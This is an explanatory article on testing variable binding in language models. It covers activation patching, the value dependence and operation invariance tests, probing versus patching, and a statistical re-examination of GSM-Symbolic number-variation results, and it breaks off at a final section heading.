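# Variable binding in language models: value dependence and operation invariance as tests

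## What it means to bind a value to a variable, and how a model is tested for it

Variable binding means associating a name with a value, so that later steps can use the value through the name. A computer program does this whenever it runs a line such as x=52. Language models are neural networks trained to predict text, and they have no built-in facility for binding. Yet they can often complete a prompt like "x=52, y=21, x+y=" correctly, with 73. A program would do this by storing the two assignments, looking up the value of each name in "x+y", and adding the values. The expression "x+y" contains no numbers, so the values to add must come from earlier in the prompt.

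It is hard to tell from a model's answer how the model produced it. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) proposed two tests for part of this problem and tried them on the language model LLaMA-13B. Both tests insert internal activity from one prompt while the model runs another. For value dependence, the inserted activity comes from a prompt in which the variable has a different value, and the answer should change to match. For operation invariance, it comes from a prompt that differs only in the operation, such as subtraction instead of addition, and the answer should stay the same.

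### Variables, values and dereferencing

A variable is a name that can stand for different values. In the prompt above, x and y are variables and 52 and 21 are their values. Binding ties x to 52, and dereferencing means using the name to find its value, which can take several steps. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, give the example of a program that contains b=8, q=b and z=q. To find the value of z, one goes from z to q, from q to b, and from b to 8. They call the number of assignments followed the referential depth, which is three for z. Both variables in the arithmetic prompt have a depth of one.

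A conventional computer binds variables using addressable memory. The variable's name serves as an address, assignment writes a value to that address, and any later use of the name reads the value back. The same addition procedure therefore works for every pair of values, and this separation of procedure from values makes binding useful. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, have no such memory built in. Wu and colleagues place the question of whether neural networks have variables at all within a long dispute between classicist and connectionist theories of cognition.

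The opening prompt is by itself a rather weak test of binding, because a system can answer it correctly without matching each value to the right name. A system that swapped 52 and 21 would still answer 73, since order doesn't affect a sum, and so would a system that ignored the names and added every number in the prompt. Testing "x-y=" would reveal the mistake, since the swapped values give -31 instead of 31, and so would "x+x=", where the right answer is 104.

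### Three hypotheses about a correct answer

A model that answers 73 might be matching the whole prompt to patterns it memorised in training. In the simplest version, its training data included "x=52, y=21, x+y=73" or something very close to it, and nothing inside the model represents the value of x separately from the rest of the prompt. The number of possible prompts makes this version less plausible. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit values and 650 ordered pairs of different letters to use as names, which gives over five million prompts for addition alone. Matching only fragments of the prompt would need far less storage and is harder to rule out.

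Davies and colleagues began with a different hypothesis, that the model copies the values to the place where it forms the answer and then calculates. On this view, some parts of the network bring over the 52, and others combine it with the 21. This hypothesis doesn't specify how the model does the arithmetic. After copying the values, the model could use a patchwork of rules rather than the column addition that children learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models on prompts with plain numbers, such as "226 - 68 =". They found that many individual neurons respond to simple numerical patterns and raise the probability of answers that fit. One neuron, for instance, raises the probability of results between 150 and 180 in subtraction. They call the combination a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a store of memorised sums nor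 a single algorithm.

The hypothesis that the model copies values also leaves open how it picks the right one. A model could take the first number in the prompt as its first operand and never use the name x, but it would then go wrong if the assignments came in the other order, as in "y=21, x=52, x-y=". A stronger hypothesis is that the model also keeps a separate representation of the variable, which stands for x whether x is 52 or 34, and uses it to find the value the prompt assigned.

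All of these models give the answer 73. A tester can learn more by choosing the questions carefully, especially if the tester also controls the training data. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer on sums modulo 59 (sums that start again from zero at 59) in which either operand could be a number or a variable. They withheld about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers in every form, so if they withheld 1+3, the training data contained neither "1+3" nor a prompt that set c to 1 and asked for c+3. The model scored 99.4% on the withheld sums. This behaviour alone rules out the possibility that this model looks up whole prompts, but it doesn't show whether the model simply copies the number or copies it by way of a represented variable. The same check is much harder to run on a commercial-scale model, because its training text may contain almost any short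 sum.

Accuracy can also mislead when it is well above chance. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on 17-line programs whose last line asks for the value of one variable. Its accuracy rose from about 12% to 56% while it relied mostly on the numbers in the first two lines. Long chains of assignments tended to start near the top of these programs, so this shortcut often gave the right answer, and accuracy passed 90% when the answer was on the first line. Anyone who saw only the overall score would have credited the model with a skill it did not yet have. Choosing between the hypotheses requires examining the model's internals, and a few parts of the transformer are enough for that.

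### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or symbols. Some models treat 52 as one token and others split it into digits. If each number is one token and we ignore spaces, the opening prompt has twelve token positions, from the first "x" to the closing "=". The final token, "=", matters more than the others because the model predicts the answer from the information accumulated there.

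Each position has its own residual stream, a long list of numbers (a vector) that starts out as an encoding of the token. The model then runs through a stack of layers, and every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the standard formula:

$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

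Here r is the residual stream at token position t, ℓ is the layer number, and the other two terms are the contributions of that layer's attention heads and MLP. Because layers add to the stream, information from one layer can still be available many layers later. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) therefore treats the stream as a shared channel through which early and late parts of the network interact.

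Attention heads move information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that a head reads the residual streams at its own position and earlier ones, weights what it reads from each, and writes the result into the stream at its own position. Exoo and colleagues describe two sets of weights in a head, one that determines which positions it reads from and another that determines what information it takes from them. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works within a single position. It can transform what the stream already contains in ways that adding vectors cannot, but it cannot bring in information from other positions. Below, "component" means one attention head or one MLP layer.

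This design restricts how a model could bind x to 52. Attention heads cannot read from later positions, so at the first "x" the model has no information about the number that comes two tokens later. The position of "52" is the earliest one where the model can combine the name with the value. The final "=" starts with no information about either number, and an MLP layer there can add 52 and 21 only after attention heads have moved them, or something derived from them, to that position. Alternatively, the model could compute the sum before the final token, for example at the "y" of "x+y", and move the result to the "=".

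There is good evidence that Llama-3-8B adds plain numbers by moving them to the final token over a short span of layers and doing the calculation there. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, removed most of the model's ways of passing information between token positions. In nearly the first half of the layers, no position could receive prompt-specific information from another. After that, only the final token could draw on the others, and only in two layers. The restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the A+B+C prompts that the full model gets right.

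The same stripped-down network failed almost completely when variables replaced the numbers. Mamidanna and colleagues set a to one number and b to another in a line of Python and asked what "print(a + b)" should print. The full model was right 99.9% of the time, but the stripped-down network recovered only 0.1% of those answers. The full model does about as well when the same sum is written with numbers, so you can't tell from its answers that the version with variables needs extra processing. That processing may not be variable binding, though, because the stripped-down network did nearly as badly on word problems about cookies, which contain no variables.

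### Activation patching

Removing parts of a network shows that the parts are needed for something. To find out whether a component carries the value of x in particular, researchers use activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention. An activation is what a component outputs on a given prompt, and patching replaces it with what the same component outputs on another. Suppose the prompt of interest, the original, is "x=52, y=21, x+y=", and the alternate prompt is "x=34, y=21, x+y=", whose answer is 55. For one attention head the procedure goes like this:

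1. Run the model on the alternate prompt and save the head's output at the final token.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and note its answer, 73.
3. Run the original prompt again, but when the computation reaches that head, overwrite its output with the saved one. Let all later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
4. Read the answer.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, counts this as two prompts and three runs. If the answer changes to 55, the inserted activation was enough, in that setting, to make the model behave as if x were 34. If the answer stays at 73, the head may be unrelated to the value of x.

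Most results fall somewhere in between. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the output of a patched run typically lies between those of the two unpatched ones, so researchers need a measure of partial change. Nikankin and colleagues use the following, where r is the original's answer, r′ the alternate's answer, P the probability before patching and P* the probability after it:

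$$E(r, r') = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 73 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 55 from 0.02 to 0.2. The first fraction is 9 and the second is 1, so E is 5. The model still gives 73 a higher probability than 55, even though an E of 5 looks like a large effect. Requiring the model's answer to switch is a stricter criterion, but it can miss a component that makes a partial contribution.

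Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of alternate prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching locates components that deal with the landmark if the alternate is about the Louvre, and components that deal with the language if the alternate asks the same thing in Italian. In the arithmetic case, an alternate that changes only x misses every component that registers that the task is a sum or that the answer must be a number, because those components do the same on both prompts. Nikankin and colleagues drew their alternates at random, for instance "21 + 17 =" against "226 - 68 =". This suits a search for everything involved in arithmetic, but it would be a poor way to find what carries x, since both numbers and the operation change at once.

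This targeting is the main advantage of patching over setting a component's activation to zero. Zeroing disturbs everything the component contributes and can put the network in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Patching in an activation from a similar prompt reduces both problems.

A null result needs more caution than a positive one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little in normal operation but take over when another head is disrupted. Two heads might also both carry 52 to the final token, so replacing the value in one could leave the answer at 73. Researchers can address this by patching several components together, and Davies and colleagues search for a whole set of components for which the patch works. Positive results show what happens only on the kind of prompts in the experiment, and a head that carries x in two-number sums may do something else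 in prose.

### Original, alternate and target

An experimenter with a hypothesis about a component can write down the answer a patch should produce before running it. Davies and colleagues call this expected answer the target. It can be the original prompt's answer, the alternate prompt's answer, or a third value. The original prompt, the alternate prompt and the target form a triple, and a set of these triples is a desideratum, which specifies how the components the experimenter is looking for should behave.

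All three kinds of target can arise for the same components. Take components that bring the value of x to the final token and carry nothing else, and keep "x=52, y=21, x+y=" as the original, with its answer of 73:

| Alternate prompt | Answer to the alternate | Target after patching | Kind of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| x=52, y=15, x+y= | 67 | 73 | the original's answer |
| x=34, y=21, x+y= | 55 | 55 | the alternate's answer |
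| x=34, y=15, x+y= | 49 | 55 | a third value |

The original prompt has x=52 and y=21, and the patch replaces its value of x with the value from an alternate prompt. If the alternate changes only y, to 15, the patch replaces 52 with 52 and the answer should not change. If the alternate changes only x, to 34, the answer should become the alternate's. If it changes both, the patched run should add the alternate's 34 to the original's 21 and give 55, which is the answer to neither prompt.

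Not all of these targets can distinguish components that carry x from components that write the finished sum to the final token. Patching the second kind would transplant the alternate's answer each time (67, then 55, then 49), so they would pass the middle row of the table and fail the first and last. When the target is the alternate's answer, a success is therefore compatible with either kind of component, and deciding between them requires another triple.

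Value dependence and operation invariance use only the first two kinds of target. The target is the alternate's answer for value dependence and the original's answer for operation invariance.

### Why reading a value out is not enough

An older and simpler way to look for the value of x inside a model is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts x from the model's activations. Researchers record the activations at some layer and position over many prompts, train the probe on them, and test it on new prompts. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about x. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, credits the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of what model activations contain, and urges caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information.

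Probe results need careful interpretation because the model may not use the value a probe finds. For example, a probe might recover 52 from the final token in a late layer, after the model has already done the addition and the 52 no longer affects the answer. Patching directly tests whether the value affects the answer.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that neither probing nor activation patching can substitute for the other. Huang and Chang applied both methods to the same positions in a vision transformer fine-tuned to count simple shapes in an image. In the middle layers, moving the activation of one object from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count only poorly from such positions. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching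 the objects no longer had any effect. The study covers one small model and artificial images, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are in language models.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also suggests that many of the features that make a probe accurate have little effect on the model's behaviour. The paper breaks activations into separate features and removes some of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model use flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number that only the probe uses.

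Probing and patching can still support each other. Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and position of Llama3-8B to recover the answer to a sum, and the probes succeeded only at the final token, from about the middle layers onward. They had separately found through patching that MLP layers in that region strongly affect the output. Together, these results are stronger evidence that these layers write the answer than either would be alone.

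Patching can show that an activation affects a model's output without showing what information the activation carries, a weakness that probing does not share. In one of Huang and Chang's tests, the original image had one object and the alternate had three. Patching raised the model's count to 2 but never to 3, so the activation did not carry an accurate count. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) reports a related problem in a study of how language models bind roles to the things that fill them. In two of three models, an intervention changed what the model output about the roles, but the test for an effect on the binding itself found none.

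Specifying the exact output an intervention should produce helps rule out random disturbance as the cause of a change. Almost any disturbance could make 73 less likely when activations from a prompt with x=34 are inserted. But a random disturbance is unlikely to explain the result if the insertion produces 55 and other alternates produce the numbers their triples specify. On the study's project page, Davies and colleagues say they built the search around desiderata because earlier methods could locate the components that matter for a task but could not determine what those components do.

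## Value dependence: the answer follows the value of the variable

Value dependence tests whether a set of components carries the value of x to the final token. The set passes if patching in its activations from a prompt where x has a different value changes the model's answer to that prompt's answer.

### The definition and a worked example

Davies and colleagues wanted components that copy the value of x into the final token's residual stream. They therefore patched only what each component adds to that stream, and left its output at every other position alone. Let M(o) be the model's answer to the original prompt o, and let M(o; C ← a) be its answer to o when a set of components C takes its activations from the alternate prompt a. The set passes on this pair of prompts if

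$$M(o;\ C \leftarrow a) = M(a)$$

The two prompts give x different values and should otherwise match, since a change in y would call for a different target.

Suppose the original prompt is "x=52, y=21, x+y=", with the answer 73, and the alternate is "x=32, y=21, x+y=", with the answer 53. In a normal run on the original, the value-copying components bring 52 to the final token, other components bring 21, and later ones add the two. After patching, the final token receives 32 instead of 52 but still receives 21, so the later components should produce 53. The model passes only if it answers 53, even though the correct answer to the prompt it is running is 73. With subtraction, the same patch should change the answer from 31 to 11.

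The test excludes a component that copies only y, because it carries 21 on both prompts and patching it leaves the answer at 73. A component can also contribute to binding and still fail, because value dependence tests for the value after the model has found it. For example, one attention head might pass on where the value of x is stored, and a later head might use that location to fetch the number. The location is the same in both prompts, so patching the first head doesn't change the answer.

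How strict the test is depends on the scoring. Davies and colleagues counted a patch as successful if the model predicted the first digit of the target correctly. This distinguishes 73 from 53, but an alternate with x=54 would have the answer 75, which starts with the same digit as 73, so a patch that did nothing would count as a success. They drew the first digits of the expected answers evenly from 1 to 9 to keep the targets varied. Some coincidences remain, so a success rate means little without the unpatched model's rate for comparison.

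First-digit scoring also makes it hard to tell whether the patch moved the whole value. The numbers 52 and 32 differ only in the tens digit, so a component that carried just that digit would pass. Using x=37 in the alternate would not fix this, because the full answer would be 58 and a patch that moved only the tens digit would give 53, both of which begin with 5. The units digit affects the score only when it changes the carry into the tens digit, so one would need to check the complete answer to know that the patch had moved all of x.

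### Why the test is too weak alone

Components that write the finished sum to the final token pass the value dependence test as easily as components that copy x. Davies and colleagues found that a search using value dependence alone selected late MLP layers, which they think may be writing the answer.

An even less informative way to pass is to patch everything at the final token. With the contributions of all layers added up, the residual stream there is

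$$r_{\text{final}} = e_{=} + \sum_{c} c(o)$$

Here e is the encoding of "=", and c(o) and c(a) are what component c adds on the original and alternate prompts. Both prompts end in the same token, so replacing every c(o) with c(a) gives exactly the stream that the alternate prompt produces. The model must then make the same prediction as it does on the alternate prompt. This would happen in any transformer, even one that had memorised each prompt together with its answer and never represented the value of x.

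LLaMA-13B has 1,640 components by this count, and patching all of them would achieve a perfect score without locating anything. Davies and colleagues avoid this by adding a penalty that favours masks with few patched components, but the penalty can't distinguish a few components that copy x from a few that write the sum.

Less obviously, a head that copies both operands to the final token also passes, because y is 21 in both prompts and patching the head just replaces 21 with 21. The penalty should remove heads that copy only y, since patching them doesn't improve the score, but it gives no reason to drop a head that copies both. Testing operation invariance doesn't rule out such a head either if both variables keep their values while the operation changes.

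### A stricter variant that changes y as well

Davies and colleagues note that other desiderata are possible. A stricter version of value dependence would change both variables and target an answer that belongs to neither prompt. For example, if the original prompt stays the same and the alternate is "x=32, y=61, x+y=", the alternate's answer is 93, but components that copy only x should give 32+21, or 53.

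If the original has values x and y and the alternate has x′ and y′, copying x gives x′+y and copying the answer gives x′+y′. These are equal only when y′=y. The following table shows what each kind of component should do when patched into the original, whose unpatched answer is 73. The entries follow from the definitions and are not experimental results.

| What the patched components do | Ordinary test (x=32, y=21) | Stricter variant (x=32, y=61) |
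|---|---|---|
| copy x only | 53 | 53 |
| copy y only | 73 | 113 |
| copy both x and y | 53 | 93 |
| write the finished sum | 53 | 93 |
| everything at the final token | 53 | 93 |

With a target of 53, the stricter variant accepts only the first row. It would therefore reject a mask that patches the whole final token, and it would show whether the selected heads carry y along with x. It can't show why a mask gives 93, however. Such a mask may contain components that copy both operands, which would interest someone studying binding, or components that only write the answer. Telling these apart requires changing the operation.

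The possible answers need to differ from one another. If the alternate were x=32 and y=41, its answer would also be 73, and copying the answer would look like no effect. The values above give 73, 53, 113 and 93, which start with different digits, so we can tell them apart even if we score only the first digit.

A search for components that pass the stricter variant would also need a new objective. Davies and colleagues trained their mask on the difference between the logits for the original's answer and the alternate's answer, where logits are the raw scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. In the stricter variant those answers are 73 and 93, but the target is 53, so the objective would have to reward 53 over both.

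A model could pass this test perfectly using a head that always copies the first number in the prompt, because the original and alternate prompts both assign x first.

### Changing the numbers in a word problem

Patching everything at the final token has the same effect on the answer as running the alternate prompt. Running other prompts is also the older, behavioural way to test whether a model's answers depend on the values it is given. Researchers change the numbers in a maths problem and check whether the model still gets it right.

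In the behavioural test, the whole model runs on the prompt with the new number, and it passes if it answers correctly. In the internal test, only the patched components take their activations from that prompt, and the model passes if it gives a particular wrong answer. High accuracy on the behavioural test therefore doesn't show which components carry the numbers. A model that does badly on it may have failed to find the values, made arithmetic errors, or misunderstood the problem.

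The best-known behavioural test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues. They turned questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, into templates that generate variants. In a typical problem, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and the model must work out how many are left after they eat 35. This requires something like variable binding, since the model has to keep each number attached to the right person or event. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants than on the original questions, and concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning. *VAR-MATH* (2025), which also varies the numbers in maths problems, concludes that many reinforcement learning methods, which train models by rewarding correct answers, fail to generalise beyond specific numerical forms.

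*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines the first of these results with 20 of the 25 models, all with openly available weights and between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Some questions are harder than others, and all variants of a question share much of its difficulty, so the statistical model gives each question its own term. In a simplified notation, the fuller version of the model is

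$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2 \gamma + u_q$$

V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original question, γ measures the size of the integers in the problem, and u is the term for question q. The first analysis leaves out γ. If β₁ is negative, the model does worse on variants than on originals of the same difficulty.

Without γ, the drop was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. After a correction for running 20 tests at once, it remained significant only for phi-2, a small Microsoft model whose accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%. This is much weaker support for a general failure than the original study suggested, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, a much more lopsided split than we would expect if changing the numbers made no difference. But all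 20 models answered the same questions, so any peculiarity of the variants would shift the accuracy of many models in the same direction.

The variants do have such a peculiarity, since their integers tend to be larger than those in GSM8K. In the re-evaluation, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the two distributions, is 0.12. This means that the share of integers below some cut-off is 12 percentage points smaller in the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, although *GSM-Symbolic* itself reports more three-digit answers than in GSM8K. They also argued that arithmetic was unlikely to explain the large drop on GSM-P2, a harder version of their benchmark, because its numbers are about as long as those in the main set. That comparison is between two sets of variants, so it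 doesn't help to explain a gap between the variants and GSM8K.

When the analysis included γ to account for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models where it had been. Number size doesn't explain the whole drop in those four, however. The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer on variants with the odds on originals, so 1 means no difference. Adding γ moved it from 0.33 to 0.59 in Phi-3.5-mini, which removes about half of the effect on the logarithmic scale, but only from 0.42 to 0.49 in gemma-2b, a small Google model, which removes less than a fifth. The remaining effects in the four models can't be distinguished from zero, but a larger test might well find that some of them are real.

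### The case for a binding failure in gemma-2b

To look for causes, the researchers ran the eight models with four more prompt formats. Two ask for solutions in plain language, and two ask for a Python function, which a computer then runs. In the structured plain-language format, the model first lists and describes the given quantities, then states what it has to find, and then calculates.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* attributes a drop to fragile variable binding in gemma-2b alone. Its drop persisted under the simple plain-language format, even after the correction for multiple tests, and disappeared under the structured one. The proposed explanation is that writing out the list does some of the binding for the model, because each value then stands next to a description of what it belongs to. The accuracies, in per cent, make this less convincing:

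| Prompt format | Original questions | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic's format | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| simple plain language | 21.0 | 10.9 |
| structured plain language | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| simple code | 14.0 | 13.4 |
| structured code | 16.0 | 13.4 |

Accuracy on the variants rose by 3.6 points from the simple to the structured plain-language format, while accuracy on the original questions fell by 9. The gap therefore narrowed mostly because the model got worse at the originals. If the structured format had mainly made binding easier, the variants should have caught up with the originals, with no obvious reason for accuracy on the originals to fall. The figures fit about as well with a model that had seen some of the original questions in training and recalled them less reliably in an unfamiliar format. The researchers acknowledge that the patterns may reflect how common each format was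 in the training data. They present the binding explanation as a hypothesis and say that confirming it would take methods such as activation patching.

They attribute phi-2's drop to weak arithmetic. The drop persisted in both plain-language formats but vanished when the model wrote code, as did its difficulty with large numbers. The code result alone can't show whether arithmetic or lookup was the problem, because the Python interpreter does both. Once the model has written `chocolates_leah_before = 32`, it no longer has to retrieve the 32 itself. The stronger evidence for weak arithmetic is that the structured list didn't help phi-2, whose accuracy still fell from 63.0% on the originals to 46.0% on the variants.

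The other models seem to fail for different reasons. Llama-3-8B gave many empty answers in the new plain-language formats, which the researchers compare to a person failing at two tasks at once. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no better explanation than reliance on patterns learned in training. The re-evaluation included no recent models, so its results may not carry over to current frontier systems. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, but on a different manipulation from the same benchmark, which adds supposedly irrelevant information to the questions. Removing the questions in which that information could reasonably have mattered drastically reduced the drop in performance.

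Reading the written solutions would be an easy check on the binding hypothesis before any patching. In one problem from the re-evaluation, a child has 71 building blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 stacking rings, and Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote that these add up to 158 instead of 148. The model picked out all three values correctly and then added them wrongly, but an accuracy score records this in the same way as a failure to find the values.

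## Operation invariance: the value stays the same whatever is done with it

Components that write the sum pass the value dependence test because the sum changes whenever x does. To exclude them, Davies and colleagues added a second test, operation invariance, which keeps both numbers fixed and changes the operation the model has to perform on them.

### The definition and a worked example

Davies and colleagues were looking for components that addition and subtraction share. A shared component should bring the same value of x to the final token whichever operation the prompt contains, so its activation from a subtraction prompt should work just as well in an addition prompt. In the notation introduced for value dependence, a set of components C passes on a pair of prompts if the patched model still gives the original's answer:

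$$M(o;\ C \leftarrow a) = M(o)$$

Here o and a give x and y the same values and differ only in the operation. As before, the patch replaces only what the components add to the final token's residual stream.

Suppose the original prompt is "x=52, y=21, x+y=", whose answer is 73, and the alternate is "x=52, y=21, x-y=", whose answer is 31. Value-copying components bring 52 to the final token on both prompts, so patching them from the alternate prompt replaces 52 with 52. The rest of the network still receives the 21 and the plus sign, so the answer stays at 73. Answer-writing components hold 31 on the alternate prompt, so patching them changes the answer to 31. If the two prompts are swapped, patching the copying components should leave the answer at 31, and patching the answer-writing components should change it to 73.

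First-digit scoring distinguishes 73 from 31, but it fails when the sum and the difference start with the same digit. With two-digit values, this can happen only if the two results have different lengths. For example, 24 and 20 give 44 and 4, while 60 and 45 give 105 and 15. On those prompts, a component that writes the answer would pass the test by accident.

The definition applies to the answer, not the activations. A head could add a slightly different vector to the residual stream when the prompt contains a minus sign and still pass, as long as later layers treated both vectors as 52.

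### Why this test is too weak alone

A run with no patch passes the operation invariance test because, by definition, it gives the same answer as the original. But the unpatched LLaMA-13B scored 91% on addition and subtraction, presumably because it got some of the prompts wrong.

Any component that does the same thing on both prompts also passes. This includes a head that copies only y, a component that detects that the answer must be a number, and a head that contributes almost nothing. Much of the network would probably pass if patched one component at a time. A search that combined operation invariance with a penalty on the number of patched components could satisfy both by selecting none.

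### Candidate components against both tests

The table below shows what each kind of component should do under both tests. The original is always "x=52, y=21, x+y=", with the answer 73. For value dependence, the alternate sets x to 32, so the target is 53. For operation invariance, the alternate replaces the plus with a minus, and the target stays 73. The entries follow from the definitions, assuming each component does exactly what the first column describes.

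| Patched components | Value dependence (target 53) | Operation invariance (target 73) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy x | 53, pass | 73, pass | they carry 32 when x is 32, and 52 when only the operation differs |
| copy y | 73, fail | 73, pass | y is 21 in every prompt, so the patch changes nothing |
| write the answer | 53, pass | 31, fail | they carry the alternate's answer |
| carry the operation | 73, fail | 31, fail | they carry a plus when only x differs, and a minus when the operation does |
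| copy x only when adding | 53, pass | unclear, fail | they carry nothing on a subtraction prompt, so the 52 goes missing |
| copy x, together with others that carry the operation | 53, pass | 31, fail | the patch brings in 52 along with a minus |
| none | 73, fail | 73, pass | the model runs as usual |

Only components that copy x pass both tests here, although a head that copies y along with x would pass as well.

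Components that write the answer produce the same two numbers as a mixture of copiers and operation carriers, so a researcher who sees 53 and then 31 can't tell whether to discard the whole set or just remove a few components. An alternate prompt that changes x, y and the operation at once, such as "x=64, y=35, x-y=", would help. Components that write the answer should then give 29. The mixture should bring in 64 and the minus but leave y at 21, which gives 43, and components that copy only x should give 64+21, or 85. A mixture that also copied y would still give 29, because it would supply both values and the operation.

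Heads that copy x only when adding fail this test clearly only when the original prompt is an addition and the alternate a subtraction. In the reverse case, the patch inserts a 52 into a run where other heads have presumably already supplied one, so the model might ignore the extra copy and still answer 31. Testing value dependence on subtraction prompts provides another check, because these heads carry nothing on either prompt and patching them would not change the answer.

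A set of heads could also pass both tests even if no head in it copies x under both operations. Suppose one head copies x only when the model adds, another copies it only when the model subtracts, and the mask includes both. Patching from a subtraction prompt into an addition prompt stops the first head from copying x but makes the second copy 52. If later layers can use the value from either head, the answer stays at 73. A pass therefore shows that the set as a whole supplies x under both operations, but finding out whether each head does requires patching them separately.

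### Could copying depend on the operation?

A head can copy x differently when adding only if information about the operation reaches it before it copies. There is some evidence for this order in a larger model, the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) tested it on pairs of grade-school word problems. Some pairs differed by one operation, and others only in the numbers.

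For the operation, Qu and Gomes paired each problem with an extended version whose extra clause required one more step. They padded the original with a clause that needed no calculation, so that a difference in length couldn't explain the results. They then gave both prompts the same written solution, which was complete for the original problem and one step short for the extended one. They ran the extended problem and replaced the residual stream at the last token of the solution with the one from the original. If that stream carried the original problem's plan, the model should treat the solution as finished and move on to its final answer.

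They measured this by the probability of the marker that introduces the final answer, scaled so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means the model behaved as it does on the shorter problem. The effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36. By layer 36, the model seems to have determined which operations the problem needs.

The numbers appeared slightly later. At the position just before the answer, probes for the numbers used in the calculation performed at chance until layer 40, where their accuracy jumped to 0.77. Problems built from the same template, differing only in details such as names and numbers, also began to look different from one another at that layer. The probes used prompts that asked for an answer directly, whereas the patching used written solutions, so reading the two as a single timeline is a bit risky.

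If the order is right, heads in this model could adapt what they copy to the operation, but the results don't show that any of them do. The patching replaced the whole residual stream at a position, so it can't separate heads that carry numbers from components that carry the plan. The pairs that differ by one operation resemble the pairs used to test operation invariance, but Qu and Gomes wanted the patch to change what the model did. To test operation invariance here, one would patch only the heads that bring in the numbers and check that the answer didn't change.

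### Sensitivity and specificity

The two tests work together much as sensitivity and specificity do in medicine. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a diagnostic test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Neither figure is very informative alone, because a test can achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging everyone or perfect specificity by flagging nobody.

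Patching everything at the final token passes value dependence perfectly but fails operation invariance, because the patch also carries over the minus sign's effects. Patching nothing does the reverse. In a search for components, value dependence favors adding those that carry x, and operation invariance favors leaving out those that also carry the operation or the answer. When Davies and colleagues searched with value dependence alone, the resulting mask scored only 11% on operation invariance.

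The comparison with medicine makes operation invariance seem more thorough than it is. A good estimate of specificity comes from a varied group of people who don't have the disease, including some with similar illnesses. Operation invariance covers only one kind of irrelevant change, a change in what is done with the value. A component can pass the test and still respond to other features of the prompt that should not affect the value of x.

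### Names, positions and larger numbers

One such feature is the variable's name. Suppose a head copies whatever number follows "x=". That head passes the operation invariance test because both prompts contain "x=52". To test whether the name matters, the alternate prompt could be "k=52, y=21, k+y=", again with a target of 73. This prompt has no "x=", so the head would copy nothing and the patched run would lack the value 52.

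Evidence from word problems suggests that names may matter less by the time a model answers. Qu and Gomes used a linear probe to detect names and other story words, such as "Janet" or "ducks", at the position just before the answer in Llama-3.3-70B. The probe's accuracy was 0.78 before layer 22 and 0.53, about chance, from that layer on. However, a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, and the heads that look up a value may still use its name at earlier positions.

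Operation invariance does not test whether a component depends on a variable's position in the prompt. A head that always copies the first number passes the test as long as every prompt assigns x first. With the alternate prompt "y=21, x=52, x+y=", it would carry 21 instead of 52, and the patched run would give 21+21, or 42, instead of the target, 73. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) gives a reason to test reordered assignments on more than toy examples. It found a direction in model activations that encodes an "ordering ID", then edited activations of Llama2-7B along that direction to test whether order affects how the model binds attributes to entities. If a model tracks bindings partly by order, reordering the assignments could disrupt components that still work when the operation changes.

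The range of values also needs its own test. Davies and colleagues used two-digit numbers, so their results don't show whether the same components carry 352. Suppose these components carry only the last two digits and something else supplies the 3. An operation invariance test with x=352 in both prompts wouldn't reveal this, because the patch would replace 52 with 52. A value dependence test would reveal it if x were 52 in the original prompt and 352 in the alternate. The target would be 373, but patching these components would leave the answer at 73.

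### The same operation for every value

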